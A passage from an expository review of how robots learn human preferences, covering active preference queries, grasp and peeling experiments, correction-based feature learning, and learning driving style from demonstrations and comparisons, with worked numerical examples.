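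The lower policy learns from the same records as the motion model. Each record contains a context, a motion and the estimated reward of its outcome, R. The algorithm weights each motion in proportion to exp((R − V)/η), where V is a typical reward for that context, and fits a new distribution of motions to the weighted records. The number η controls how much more weight better motions get, and the algorithm sets it to keep the new distribution close to the old one. Staying close makes sense because the reward models are reliable only near what the robot has already tried.

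### Asking only when the answer would matter

After an attempt, the robot can ask a person to compare its outcome with the previous one. It first computes how much each possible answer would change the outcome model, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It asks only if the expected change exceeds a threshold λ:

P(A preferred)·KL(after "A", now) + P(B preferred)·KL(after "B", now) > λ.

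Suppose the model gives a 95% chance that the person will prefer A. That answer would change its beliefs by only 0.02, while the other answer would change them by 2. The expected change is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 2 ≈ 0.12, so with a threshold of 0.3 the robot doesn't ask. If both answers are equally likely and each would change the model's beliefs by 0.4, the robot asks. When two outcomes are nearly identical, both answers are also about equally likely, but neither would change the model's beliefs much, so the robot doesn't ask.

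Pinsler and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated arm that throws a ball at a target on a hilly landscape. The upper policy chooses whether to throw from the left or the right, and the lower policy sets the angles and speeds of the arm's three joints at release. The outcome is how far the ball missed and how fast it left the hand. After 500 throws, the robot chose the better side 97% of the time, compared with 75% when it learned the motion model directly from comparisons, without an outcome model.

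They then varied the threshold over 200 throws. The robot asked about 60 questions at 0.3 and only about 10 at 0.9. Even with 10 questions, it chose the right side more than 95% of the time after 100 throws. By that measure alone, 10 questions would have seemed sufficient, but the average reward leveled off at 1.85, compared with about 2.05 at lower thresholds. Pinsler attributes this to the outcome model, which had learned to score low-energy throws higher but had not learned enough about the penalty for missing. That let the robot choose the nearer side but not aim well.

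A large change in the reward model may also have no effect on what the robot does. *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function* (Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues, 2015) proposed asking the person only when the answer would change the policy. The algorithm updates the policy with and without a hypothetical answer and measures the difference. In a simulated task of swinging a pendulum upright, it needed less than half as many questions as a standard rule that looks for outcomes likely to beat the best one so far, and the robot performed slightly better.

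### Grasps judged by a program

In the grasping experiment, Pinsler and colleagues simulated a robot arm with a five-fingered hand and gave it 12 demonstrations of each grasp type. With six objects, its success rate rose from 58% to 89% after 250 attempts, averaged over three runs. The improvement came from the lower level. The robot initially chose the right grasp type 97% of the time, because the algorithm matched each object's shape to stored examples. This figure fell to 70% while the reward models were still poor, then recovered to 94%.

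Pinsler's thesis includes a harder test with 20 objects, in which the success rate fell from 50% to about 25%, then recovered to only 53% after 500 attempts. Pinsler had also changed how the algorithm represented the objects' surfaces, so the larger number of objects may not be the only cause. The Gaussian process may also be responsible, because it assumes that rewards change smoothly. A grasp that barely holds an object and one that barely drops it may have similar features, but a person will value them very differently. Pinsler suggests adding two Gaussian processes together, one for whether the hand lifted the object and one for differences among successful grasps or among unsuccessful ones. This would separate the goal from the finer qualities of a grasp.

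A program, rather than a person, compared these grasps. It computed a hidden reward for each attempt, added normally distributed noise, as the outcome model assumes, and chose the attempt with the higher result. The experiments therefore show that the algorithm can learn from noisy comparisons that match its assumptions. They provide no evidence that people answer this way. A person may get tired, change their standards halfway through or care about something the program ignores. Pinsler also found it difficult to write a good hidden reward for grasping, even though the reason for using comparisons was to avoid writing one.

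Daniel and colleagues rated a real robot's grasps themselves, on a scale from −1000 to 1000. In three runs of 150 attempts, the robot learned to grasp a weighted box with 6, 12 and 27 ratings. It needed the most ratings in the run where a thumb joint failed and it had to find another way to hold the box. On a simulated reaching task, the robot learned similarly from a human rater and a noisy program. This supports using programs as stand-ins for human raters, although distance to a target is probably easier to judge consistently than the quality of a grasp. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, 2020) later fitted a Gaussian process to actively chosen comparisons and reported efficient learning in both simulation and a user study.

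### What the outcome leaves out

The program's hidden reward for grasping increases when the hand lifts the object and with the number of contacts between them, and decreases when the object turns. The outcome features do not include the number of contacts. Suppose two grasps move and turn an object identically, but one has 6 contacts before and after lifting and the other has 12. The contact term is ½·log(contacts before × contacts after), so the reward for the grasp with 12 contacts is 0.69 higher, and with the added noise the program chooses it about 69% of the time. The outcome model gets identical features for both grasps, so it has to predict 50%, however many comparisons it is trained on.

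A quality missing from the list of features can still affect what the robot learns if it correlates with a listed feature. Daniel and colleagues described each outcome only by the forces at the fingertips, yet their robot learned grasps that kept the box in its original orientation. Presumably a particular pattern of forces went with an upright box. A simple hand-written reward for reaching a certain total force also taught the robot to pick up the box, but not to keep its orientation. Such a correlation may not hold for other objects, although the robot did learn to grasp a wooden pestle using only the ratings for the box.

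The designers of a grasp measure may not know what it leaves out. In *Human-Guided Grasp Measures Improve Grasp Robustness on Physical Robot*, Balasubramanian, Xu and colleagues (2010) had seven people physically guide a robot's arm and hand to grasp everyday objects. When the robot repeated the grasps meant for lifting and shook the objects vigorously, 91% of the trials succeeded. Grasps from GraspIt!, a program that searches for good grasps in simulation, succeeded in 77% of trials, even though they scored better on two standard measures of strength. The most striking difference was that people lined up the wrist with the object's long axis or at right angles to it, to within about 5 degrees on average, compared with 23 degrees for GraspIt!. None of the standard measures the researchers had collected included this alignment. The 14 GraspIt! grasps that were within 13 degrees of it succeeded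 93% of the time.

A person comparing grasps might well prefer the aligned ones without being able to say why, but if the robot has no feature for alignment, someone would need to teach it that feature before it could learn this preference.

### Peeling with a knife

In grasping, holding an object is clearly different from dropping it, but success in peeling is a matter of degree. In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) had a person steer a real robot arm fitted with a knife through 50 strokes on cucumbers, 150 on apples and 200 on potatoes. The robot learned a first policy by imitating these strokes. For apples and potatoes, they then refined this policy with human judgments of the peels.

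One expert provided all the judgments, assigning the peel's thickness to one of six categories for each half second of a stroke and scoring the whole stroke from 0 to 9. Daniel and colleagues had defended ratings like these, arguing that a comparison conveys only one bit of information, but Pinsler and colleagues considered comparisons more reliable. For peeling, the thickness ratings have the advantage of showing which part of a stroke went wrong.

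Lin and colleagues convert both judgments to numbers between 0 and 1 and combine them into a reward for each moment. For apples, the reward is 0.85 times the thickness value plus 0.15 times the overall value. In a stroke with an overall score of 7, which converts to 0.8, the reward is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.97 when the thickness is ideal and 0.80 when the peel is slightly thick. The reward is zero when the peel is excessively thick, because the overall score doesn't count when the thickness value is below 0.1. The researchers chose these numbers by hand, and chose different ones for potatoes, where a thick peel is more acceptable.

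The robot learns from the judgments in two steps. First, a neural network learns to predict the reward from the camera images, the force readings and the knife's movement. Then a second, smaller network learns to add a correction to each movement of the original policy, which stays fixed. Its target is the difference between what the person did in the demonstration and what the original policy would do. Training weights each moment in proportion to e raised to βr, where r is the reward and β is a positive constant, so the judgments determine which parts of the demonstrations the robot copies most closely. A penalty keeps the corrections small. The robot does not search for new motions, so it probably can't learn a stroke much better than the best ones it was shown.

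Lin and colleagues tested each version on five strokes per type of produce and counted a score above 3 as a success:

| Training | Apple: success | Apple: score | Potato: success | Potato: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 60% | 3.8 | 80% | 5.9 |
| With thickness ratings | 40% | 3.8 | 60% | 4.0 |
| With overall scores | 0% | 1.4 | 60% | 4.4 |
| With both | 100% | 7.1 | 100% | 7.3 |

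With so few trials, the difference between 60% and 100% could be luck, but the apple score nearly doubled. Surprisingly, either kind of judgment alone did not improve the peeling and mostly made it worse. Policies can also differ in quality in ways that success rates don't show. In another test on potatoes, a policy with one camera succeeded in all five trials with an average score of 4.8, while a policy with two cameras succeeded in four but averaged 5.9.

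The learned reward correctly ranked more than 90% of pairs of strokes held out of training. This is good evidence that it matches the expert's judgments, but the expert was following a fixed scale, on which a medium-length thin peel gets an 8 and a long thick one a 7. Someone who wants to finish quickly and doesn't mind wasting some potato might rank them the other way around. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that adapting the reward to other users is still an open problem.

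The scale also mostly describes the peel rather than the movement of the knife. Lin and colleagues include smooth, energy-efficient motion in their definition of a good peel and write that the overall score reflects smoothness, but none of the scale's ten descriptions mentions it. A robot that moved the knife jerkily could still get a 9 if it produced a long, thin peel.

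## Robot arms taught new motion features by hand

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee over a laptop and a person pushes the arm aside. The robot has a feature for height above the table but none for distance to the laptop. The push also lifts the arm a little, so the robot infers that the person wants cups carried higher. On the next run, it carries the cup over the laptop again, but higher.

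This mistake follows from a common way of learning from pushes. The robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push and treats the result as the path the person wanted. It then changes its weights according to how the two paths differ:

new w = old w + α·(φ(corrected path) − φ(planned path)),

where α sets the size of the step. The rule assumes that the person was correcting something on the robot's list of features. Since almost any push changes several features a little, the robot nearly always finds something to learn.

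### Noticing that a feature is missing

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use the person's effort as a clue. Someone who wants the arm higher will push mostly upward, because pushing sideways as well is wasted effort. The robot therefore computes u*, the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push u:

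confidence = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is an assumed penalty on effort. In a simplified case with two dimensions, λ = 1 and height as the only known feature, the person at the laptop pushes 3 units sideways and 1 unit up. A push of 1 unit straight up would have raised the arm just as much, so the confidence is 2 / (2 × (10 − 1)) = 0.11. Someone who wants the arm higher might push 3 units up and 0.5 sideways, which gives a confidence of 2 / (2 × (9.25 − 9)) = 4.

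These confidence values are hard to interpret without calibration. Bobu and colleagues had 12 people push a real arm to correct one feature each, then computed the robot's confidence with and without that feature on its list. Confidence was significantly higher when the list included the feature. From these data, the robot can estimate the probability that a new push concerns a feature on its list, and it learns less from the push when that probability is low.

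In a user study, 12 participants corrected a robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In the half of the tasks where the robot lacked the relevant feature, the new method ended significantly closer to the desired behavior than the ordinary update rule. When the robot had the feature, the two did about equally well. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method. The researchers had shown them the desired trajectory beforehand, so everyone was teaching a known preference.

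This method keeps the robot from learning something false but doesn't teach it what the person wanted. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), which presented the first version of the method, already noted that a robot should ideally identify the missing feature too.

The robot can also overlook a missing feature, or suspect one when none is missing. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to demonstrate keeping a cup away from their bodies, some paths also happened to avoid a laptop. The robot had a feature for the laptop and none for the body, so it concluded with high confidence that these people were protecting the laptop. In another test the robot had the right feature, the distance to the table summed over the whole path. The mathematically best path drops to the table at once and stays there, but most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration looked noisy.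 The robot could infer the preference from all 12 demonstrations together. Low confidence may therefore mean that a feature is missing, or only that the robot has a poor model of how people move.

A more flexible reward function makes detection harder, because some setting of it will explain almost any single push. The robot then needs many varied corrections before it can tell that no setting explains them all.

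### Teaching a feature by moving the arm

When the robot detects that it may be missing a feature, it can ask the person to teach it. In Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), Bobu and colleagues' method from *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, the person guides the arm from a place where the feature is strong to a place where it is weak. For the laptop, the person puts the robot's hand directly above it and moves the hand away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this in several directions and from several heights. Each movement is called a "feature trace."

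The person never has to give a number. The robot assumes only that the feature decreases along the trace, so every earlier state should have a higher value than every later one. A trace in these experiments had 31 states on average, which makes 465 ordered pairs, and ten traces of that length make 4,650. A small neural network φ learns from these pairs with the same formula that links comparisons to rewards:

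P(s has more of the feature than s′) = σ(φ(s) − φ(s′)).

FERL also trains the network to give all starting points the same value and all end points the same value. Otherwise, the network could give one trace values from 10 down to 6 and another values from 3 down to 0. The points within each trace would be in the right order, but the end of the first trace would count as closer to the laptop than the start of the second. For two starting points, the target probability is 0.5. If a trace has to begin partway, the person can indicate this with a percentage.

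The traces don't directly determine how quickly the feature should fall off. A person may mind the robot being 10 cm from the laptop almost as much as 5 cm, or may mind it much less, and both fit the same order of states. The network has to fill in the spacing between states, which affects how the robot later trades distance to the laptop against other features.

After the lesson, the robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero and returns to the push it could not explain. It can now attribute the push to the laptop and update the feature's weight. Someone setting up a robot from scratch can instead teach every feature one at a time and then give a few demonstrations. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning fits the weights from those demonstrations.

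Bobu and colleagues first tested how well the network learned individual features. An expert who knew the algorithm taught six features to a real arm with seven joints. These included height above the table, whether a cup was upright, and distance to a person, which counted for more in front of the person than at their side. The researchers compared their formula for each feature with the network's values at 10,000 random positions within the arm's reach, many far from any trace. Four traces were enough for a good match on height and on a feature involving a laptop. The network learned only the general shape of the hardest feature, which penalized passing over either of two objects and, to a lesser extent, between them.

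One of the six tests put the laptop somewhere it had never been during the lesson. This checked whether the robot had learned "far from the laptop" rather than "far from this corner of the table", which are the same feature if the laptop never moves. To pass, the robot needed traces recorded with the laptop in various places, and the expert collected 40 instead of the usual 20.

### Compared with learning from raw states

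A neural network can also learn the reward directly from positions and demonstrations, without separate lessons on features. Bobu and colleagues compared FERL with a deep version of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which works this way. In three tasks, both methods started with one relevant feature and one irrelevant one, and lacked another feature that mattered. FERL got up to ten traces of the missing feature, plus corrections. The other method got up to ten demonstrations, which were about twice as long and chosen by the researchers to be as informative as possible.

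FERL's reward was closer to the true one than the deep network's at every amount of data. It also improved with more traces, while the deep network's showed no such trend. FERL produced better trajectories for 100 random pairs of start and goal positions as well. This test matters because a reward can be slightly wrong in many places without changing what the robot does.

When the robot started with no features and only height above the table mattered, ten demonstrations were enough for the deep network to produce trajectories as good as FERL's. With two or three features, the network learned roughly where the laptop or the person was but not how to weigh the features against each other, and FERL did better. A demonstration shows only the combined outcome of all the trade-offs. A trace also passes through places that a good demonstration would avoid, such as the space directly above the laptop.

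### When the lesson is poor

All of these traces came from an expert. To find out how other people would do, Bobu and colleagues had 12 people teach three features with ten traces each. Because of the pandemic, the participants dragged a simulated arm with a mouse, which several of them found frustrating. Their features were much closer to the true ones than an untrained network was. The difference from the expert's features was not statistically significant, but with only 12 people, this doesn't show that the two sets were equally good.

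When the robot was missing only one feature, FERL with the participants' features still learned a better reward than the deep network did from expert demonstrations on the real arm. This advantage disappeared when the robot had to build its whole reward from features that participants had taught. The comparison was somewhat unfair to FERL because the deep network's data all came from an expert on real hardware, but the result suggests that several mediocre features can combine to produce a poor reward.

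At home, there is no formula to compare a lesson with, so people would need another way to notice a bad one. The participants had some sense of how they had done, since those who taught all three features better than average were more certain that the robot had learned correctly, even before they saw the result. After the researchers showed everyone a 3D picture of the learned feature, people tended to become more confident in their teaching. This picture is probably the most practical check for a feature like distance to a laptop. It would be less helpful for comfort, which Bobu and colleagues mention as a feature that people might not know how to teach.

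They also suggest running the confidence test again to check whether the enlarged list of features explains the person's input. This would catch a feature unrelated to the push, but not a wrong feature that happens to fit. For example, if the person always moves away from the laptop to the left, the network may learn "left," which also explains a push to the left.

The researchers also told participants which feature to teach, so the study did not test whether people can identify it themselves. A person who has just pushed an arm away has to work out what bothered them.

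### Asking which movements are alike

People who can't name a feature may still recognize that two movements are alike in the way that matters. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, show a person three trajectories and ask which two are most similar. A network turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers, and training moves the two similar ones closer together and the third farther away. For trajectories A and B, which the person called similar, and the odd one out, C, the penalty is

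max(d(A, B) − d(A, C) + margin, 0),

plus the same expression with A and B exchanged, where d is the squared distance between the lists. Suppose d(A, B) is 4, d(A, C) is 3 and the margin is 1. The first penalty is then 2, and it falls to zero only once A is closer to B than to C by at least the margin. The robot can use the resulting numbers as features and learn each person's reward from ordinary comparisons.

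The similarity questions are about whether paths are alike, not which one a person prefers, so the same answers can be used for people with opposite preferences. Someone who wants the cup near the laptop and someone who wants it far away can agree that two paths are alike because both keep the cup close to the laptop.

This takes many more answers than feature traces. In a simulation of an arm with four relevant features, SIRL did no better with 100 answers than a random, untrained network. With 1,000 answers, it predicted new preferences better than all the alternatives. Surprisingly, learning the features from preference comparisons, one of those alternatives, was often worse than starting from the random network. The researchers suspect that features learned this way pick up patterns that just happen to go with the preferences used in training.

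In a user study, ten people each answered 100 similarity questions about height above the table and distance to a laptop. The network trained on their pooled answers was twice as predictive of the two true features as a random network. Rewards learned on top of its features also correctly predicted a larger share of the comparisons kept out of training. When the researchers left out one person's answers and learned that person's reward on top of the other nine people's features, the accuracy was almost the same. This is encouraging for sharing features between users, but the gains were much smaller than in simulation.

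Some participants struggled when the trajectories differed in both height and distance to the laptop, because they had to decide which difference mattered more. Their answers may have depended on their preferences after all. Others judged similarity differently when they changed the viewing angle. The researchers had also told everybody what the two features were, so the study can't show that SIRL discovers features nobody has named. Because the network's output numbers have no names, a person can't look at a picture of "the laptop feature" to see that it is wrong, and can only check what the robot does with it.

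### Teaching path and speed separately

When the task is narrow enough, designers may be able to choose good features in advance. Avaei, van der Spaa and colleagues (2023), in *An Incremental Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Motion Planning*, chose four for an arm that moves objects past an obstacle. Three describe the path: height above the table, distance to the obstacle and which side of it the arm passes. The fourth is speed, which the robot records separately near the obstacle and far from it. After each run, the person can guide the arm through the whole movement, and the robot shifts its weights toward the feature totals of that demonstration.

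The robot keeps separate rewards for path and speed. It plans the path first, then decides how fast to move along it. If it planned both at once, a reward for high speed would make the arm take a needlessly long path, and a reward for being in a certain region would make it slow down there to collect more reward. Separate planning also lets people demonstrate the path without worrying about their timing. However, the robot cannot account for quantities that depend on both path and speed, such as joint acceleration.

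Fourteen people taught the arm to move tomatoes past an obstacle according to whatever preferences they chose. They spent an average of 16.5 seconds guiding it before they were satisfied, and most didn't need to give more demonstrations when the start, goal or obstacle moved. One person had a strict height preference that the algorithm failed to capture, and had to give feedback three times.

A second experiment included decoys to test whether people were simply easy to please. Everyone taught the same three path preferences: to pass on the near side, stay far from the obstacle and stay high. They then rated the learned path and two decoys, each of which violated one of these preferences. They rated the learned path clearly higher. It was also closer to their own demonstrations. Relative to the distance from start to goal, its average error was 0.14 to 0.20 in the three layouts, compared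 with 0.23 to 0.39 for the decoys. A learned path could therefore differ a fair amount from a person's demonstration and still satisfy them.

The evidence for speed is weaker. Computing the best timing took up to three minutes, so the study used a simplified method that learned a speed once and allowed no corrections. The experiment with decoys left speed out. A strong preference can also interfere with the task. If someone teaches the arm to stay close to the obstacle, the best path under the learned reward may briefly run into it. Raising the collision penalty helps, but too high a penalty starts to override the preference.

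### Guessing the feature with a language model

*Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4, then a leading language model, to guess preferences that people reveal without meaning to teach them, as when someone steers around a drill on the floor but walks straight over a shirt. The program looks for pairs of demonstrations in which the behavior differs in a way that the instruction, such as "throw away the can," doesn't explain. It sends GPT-4 descriptions of both scenes and asks for possible hidden preferences, with a probability for each. It then asks which objects matter, given the most likely preference. The program hides everything else in the camera image, and the robot learns by imitating the demonstrations, without a reward function.

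If the probabilities are too evenly spread, meaning their entropy is above 1.0, the robot asks the person instead. Three equally likely explanations have an entropy above this threshold, while a 90% to 10% split is well below it.

In nine simulated scenarios, this approach tended to succeed more often than using the instruction alone, but the improvement was statistically significant in only four. The entropy was higher for personal preferences, such as a favorite food, as it should be. Twelve people then described their preferences in words and, separately, picked the relevant objects and properties from a list. Describing preferences took much less effort than picking from the list, and robots trained with these descriptions did better than robots trained with GPT-4's best guess. The researchers judged success by each person's own selections, which tests personal preferences better than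 a standard the researchers invent.

After demonstrations of avoiding a drill, a real four-legged Spot robot with an arm also avoided a laptop, which it had never encountered in training. GPT-4 had to supply the connection, because one drill is equally good evidence that the person avoids tools or heavy objects. The entropy threshold does not catch a guess that is confident and wrong. Most of the failures on Spot, however, happened because the vision software detected an object but described it badly.

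### Corrections beside a task reward

The push at the laptop showed that one movement was better than another at that moment. In *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026), the robot uses this kind of information directly, without learning a named feature. A person watches a real arm practice and takes over with a hand controller when it does something bad. The program stores the person's action as preferred and the action the robot had proposed as rejected. The robot also gets an ordinary task reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

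Training pulls the robot's action a toward the preferred one and away from the rejected one by minimizing

g(s)·(‖a − preferred‖ − ‖a − rejected‖),

alongside the usual objective of earning task reward. The factor g(s), between 0 and 1, determines how much the preference counts in state s. For states where the person intervened, its target is σ(Q(preferred) − Q(current)), where Q estimates the future task reward after an action and "current" is what the robot would do now. Elsewhere, training pushes g toward zero, so that the robot doesn't apply a correction where nobody gave one.

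Mo and colleagues tested the trained robots without human help. The robots pressed a bell in 100% of trials, pushed a ball to its target in 70% and moved a sandbag in 68%. The best of five other methods reached 100%, 46% and 66%. Both sources of information were necessary. Success at the bell fell to 34% without learning from the task reward and to 76% with g fixed at 0.5.

They also tried worse corrections. Normally, the person moved the arm close to where it should be, but in this variant they only moved it away from danger, without helping it make progress. The success rate with the sandbag dropped from 68% to 52%, compared with a drop from 66% to 30% for a competing method that imitates the corrections. Rough corrections are less harmful when the robot treats them as better than what it was doing rather than as examples to copy.

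However, the gate g measures whether a correction helps with the task. Suppose a person intervenes because the arm is moving unpleasantly fast, although it would have succeeded. If the arm's action and the person's slower one are equally likely to succeed, the target for g is 0.5, or slightly lower if the slower action delays success. The correction still has some influence, but the task-reward objective favors the faster movement.

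The published results are success rates, times and a picture of the arm's paths at the bell. For the bell, success is a reasonable check on the movement, because an arm that comes in from the side can knock the bell over. It is a weaker check when the arm carries coffee, because a cup that passes over a laptop but arrives safely would still count as a success.

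## Driving style: what people demonstrate and what they choose

Cars routinely reach the right goal in a way someone may dislike, which for a robot arm is a special case, such as when it carries a cup over a laptop but still delivers it safely. Almost every car trip ends at the right address, and the people in the car agree on that address, but they may well disagree about how closely to follow the car ahead, how fast to take a turn and when to change lanes. Researchers call a person's habits in these matters a driving style, and usually place it on a scale from aggressive to defensive.

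The reward function still has to include the goal. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) mentions a simulated car that was rewarded for high speed on a highway and learned to spin rapidly in circles instead of driving down the road.

### Learning a style from recordings

One common feature of driving style is time headway, the distance to the car ahead divided by the driver's speed. At 20 meters per second, a gap of 30 meters is a headway of 1.5 seconds. Other features measure how hard the driver accelerates and brakes, or how much room they leave when changing lanes. In 2015, Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard used inverse reinforcement learning with features like these to learn driving styles from demonstrations.

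The algorithm can fit the weights the same way as for the taxi routes. If a driver accelerates harder and follows more closely than the model predicts, the algorithm reduces both penalties and the predicted driving becomes brisker. The destination does not affect the result, because every candidate trajectory follows the same road.

The result describes how the person drives. Anyone who uses it as an autonomous car's reward function also assumes that the person wants to be driven that way.

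### Passengers who preferred someone else's driving

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption with 15 students in a driving simulator. In the first session, each student drove a 9.6-mile course with 14 tasks, such as merging onto an expressway between two cars. In the second, they rode as passengers while the car repeated some of the tasks in four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. They rated each style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers did not tell the students that their own driving was among the four. They also changed the scenery, shuffled the tasks and smoothed the steering, because people in a pilot study had recognized their own clumsy braking.

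Basu and colleagues combined headway, braking distance, turning speed and other features into a defensiveness score. The styles that participants preferred were significantly more defensive than their own, and nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own in at least one of the four tests. But depending on the test, 80% to 93% preferred the style they believed was closest to their own. They were often wrong about which style that was, and 46% to 67% failed to identify their own driving.

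The study was small, and the statistical test counted each participant's favorites in all four tests as separate data points. The difference was significant in only two of the tests. In another, participants drove more defensively on average than the style they preferred, and one of them, watching a replay of their own drive, complained that the car left more room than they would have. The simulator didn't move, so passengers could not feel the acceleration. Some may have rejected their own driving simply because they had driven badly with unfamiliar pedals.

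Another simulator study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), found much the same. Only some participants preferred a style like their own, and most preferred a passive style that adapted to traffic. Participants had trouble recognizing their own style and gave it mediocre ratings. Only 47% clearly noticed general differences between the styles, so passengers' comparisons may be unreliable data for learning preferences.

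An algorithm could therefore fit an aggressive driver's recordings perfectly, predict their next drive almost exactly and still produce a car they wouldn't choose. More recordings of the same driver would not reveal the problem. Asking "Does this car drive like you?" is also a poor check, because people tend to say yes to whatever style they like. A better test is to let drivers ride in several unlabeled styles and pick one. The test should cover more than one kind of traffic, because in Basu and colleagues' study the gap between a person's own style and their preferred one changed significantly from task to task.

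### Choosing the next question

If people's choices are better evidence than their driving, a car could learn from choices alone. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, did this in a driving simulator by asking people to choose between two trajectories. The algorithm constructs each pair so that the answer rules out as many of the remaining reward weights as possible. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, contrasts such comparisons with asking people to rate a maneuver's safety from 1 to 10. Researchers later used the same simulator for a short test of whether a robot shares a person's values.

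With two features, we can work out the best question by hand. Let one unit of gap be 10 meters and one unit of speed be 5 mph. Suppose the person likes more of both, so we only need to learn the trade-off between them. If we plot the weight on gap along the horizontal axis and the weight on speed along the vertical axis, each possible trade-off is a direction between 0° (only the gap matters) and 90° (only speed matters). We start by treating all directions as equally likely.

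The first question offers either 10 meters more gap or 5 mph more speed. A person who picks the gap gives it the larger weight, so the direction is below 45°, which rules out half the range. Repeating the question would rule out nothing more. The best next question splits the remaining range in half at 22.5°, where the weight on speed is 0.41 times the weight on gap. To do that, it should offer 10 meters of gap against 1/0.41, or 2.4, times the original 5 mph, which is 12 mph. Five questions chosen this way narrow the range to less than 3°.

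Since people make mistakes, the real algorithm never rules out any weights completely. It multiplies the probability of each set of weights by the chance that a person with those weights would have given that answer. Weights that gave the answer a 90% chance keep 0.9 of their probability, and weights that gave it a 10% chance keep 0.1. The total probability lost is called the "volume removed." The algorithm searches for a pair of trajectories where even the less informative answer would remove a lot of volume, and considers only trajectories that the car could physically drive. In the simulator, it learned faster than methods that did not choose their questions or could not construct new trajectories to ask about.

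*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) identifies a flaw in this rule. If the two trajectories are identical, each answer has a probability of 0.5 under all weights. Either answer then removes half the volume, which is the most any question can guarantee, but it removes the same share from every set of weights, so the car learns nothing. Nearly identical trajectories cause almost the same problem. A car that doesn't know whether someone wants to merge at 20 or 30 mph might ask them to choose between 24.9 and 25.1 mph.

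Bıyık and colleagues choose questions by information gain instead. This is the same expected change in beliefs that Pinsler and colleagues' grasping robot computed, but here it is written as the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own uncertainty:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer, given the weights),

where H is the entropy in bits. For two identical trajectories, this is 1 − 1 = 0. Now take a question that divides the possible weights in half and that any person could answer without hesitation. It yields 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If people would give the expected answer only 90% of the time, it yields 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The rule therefore favors questions that are easy for the person and hard for the robot to predict.

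Even a well-chosen pair may differ in several features, so the answer doesn't show which one mattered. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) adds direct questions about features. In a lab study of driving style, participants preferred the driving learned this way to driving learned from comparisons alone.

### Starting from a demonstration

A single comparison provides at most one bit, so a robot that starts from nothing needs a lot of them. Palan and colleagues' method, DemPref, starts from a demonstration. Before the first question, it sets the probability of each set of weights w in proportion to

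exp(β·w·Φ(demonstration)),

where Φ lists the demonstration's feature totals and β is the assumed reliability of the demonstrator. Comparisons then refine this estimate. In one version, the demonstration also appears in the first question, and the person ranks it against two new trajectories. The winner takes its place in the next question.

In the driving simulator, one demonstration and 10 comparisons brought the robot about as close to the true weights as 30 comparisons without a demonstration. But on a simulated arm, where good demonstrations are harder to produce, three demonstrations led to worse results than one.

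In these simulations, a program produced the demonstrations by maximizing the true reward, so the demonstrated driving style was also the preferred one, whereas Basu and colleagues' participants did not drive the way they wanted to be driven. Suppose a driver wants either a brisk car or a gentle one, and a single brisk demonstration makes "brisk" nine times as likely as "gentle." When asked, the driver keeps choosing the gentler trajectory. The probability of that answer is 0.8 if they want a gentle car and 0.3 if they want a brisk one, so each answer multiplies the odds of "gentle" by 2.7, and three answers make it more likely than "brisk."

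With five brisk demonstrations, the odds start at 9⁵, or 59,049 to 1, and it takes 12 answers to overturn them. The formula treats the demonstrations as independent evidence about what the driver wants, although all five come from the same habits. Lowering β would help somewhat, but it treats the difference between how the driver drives and what the driver wants as random error, when the two differ consistently in one direction.

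Bıyık and colleagues prove that collecting demonstrations before comparisons gives at least as much information as the reverse order, because a demonstration is equally informative whenever it comes, but the robot can choose better questions after seeing one. The proof assumes that the same reward explains both the demonstrations and the answers. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail, and cite Basu and colleagues' result as a reason not to rely on demonstrations alone.

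### One network for three kinds of feedback

Ibarz and colleagues had already combined demonstrations with comparisons for Atari games in 2018. Their agent first imitated the demonstrations, so that people had reasonable play to compare. It then learned a reward function from the comparisons and improved through reinforcement learning. This was practical in a video game, where an agent can safely fail thousands of times.

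Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, wanted a robot arm to learn within minutes, without trial and error and without a list of features. Their method trains a neural network to score states directly, and turns all three kinds of feedback into comparisons:

- A demonstration should score higher than slightly bent copies of itself.
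- A correction should score higher than the movement it replaced, and higher than bent copies of itself.
- A trajectory that the person preferred should score higher than the one they rejected.

Each comparison adds −log σ(R(better) − R(worse)) to the training loss, again following the Bradley-Terry model. An optimizer then finds a trajectory with a high score. The method trains three such networks, and the robot can ask about pairs of trajectories on which the networks' predictions disagree.

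Mehta and Losey compared this with DemPref on 500 simulated people, who cared to different degrees about an arm's distance from a bowl, its height above the table and its distance from a ball. Each gave one demonstration and answered 10 questions. DemPref did better than the network when it had all three features. When it lacked one, it got worse as the answers came in, because it attributed them to the two features it had. The network, which had no features, did better than DemPref in that case. Asking about pairs on which the networks disagreed also worked better than asking about random pairs.

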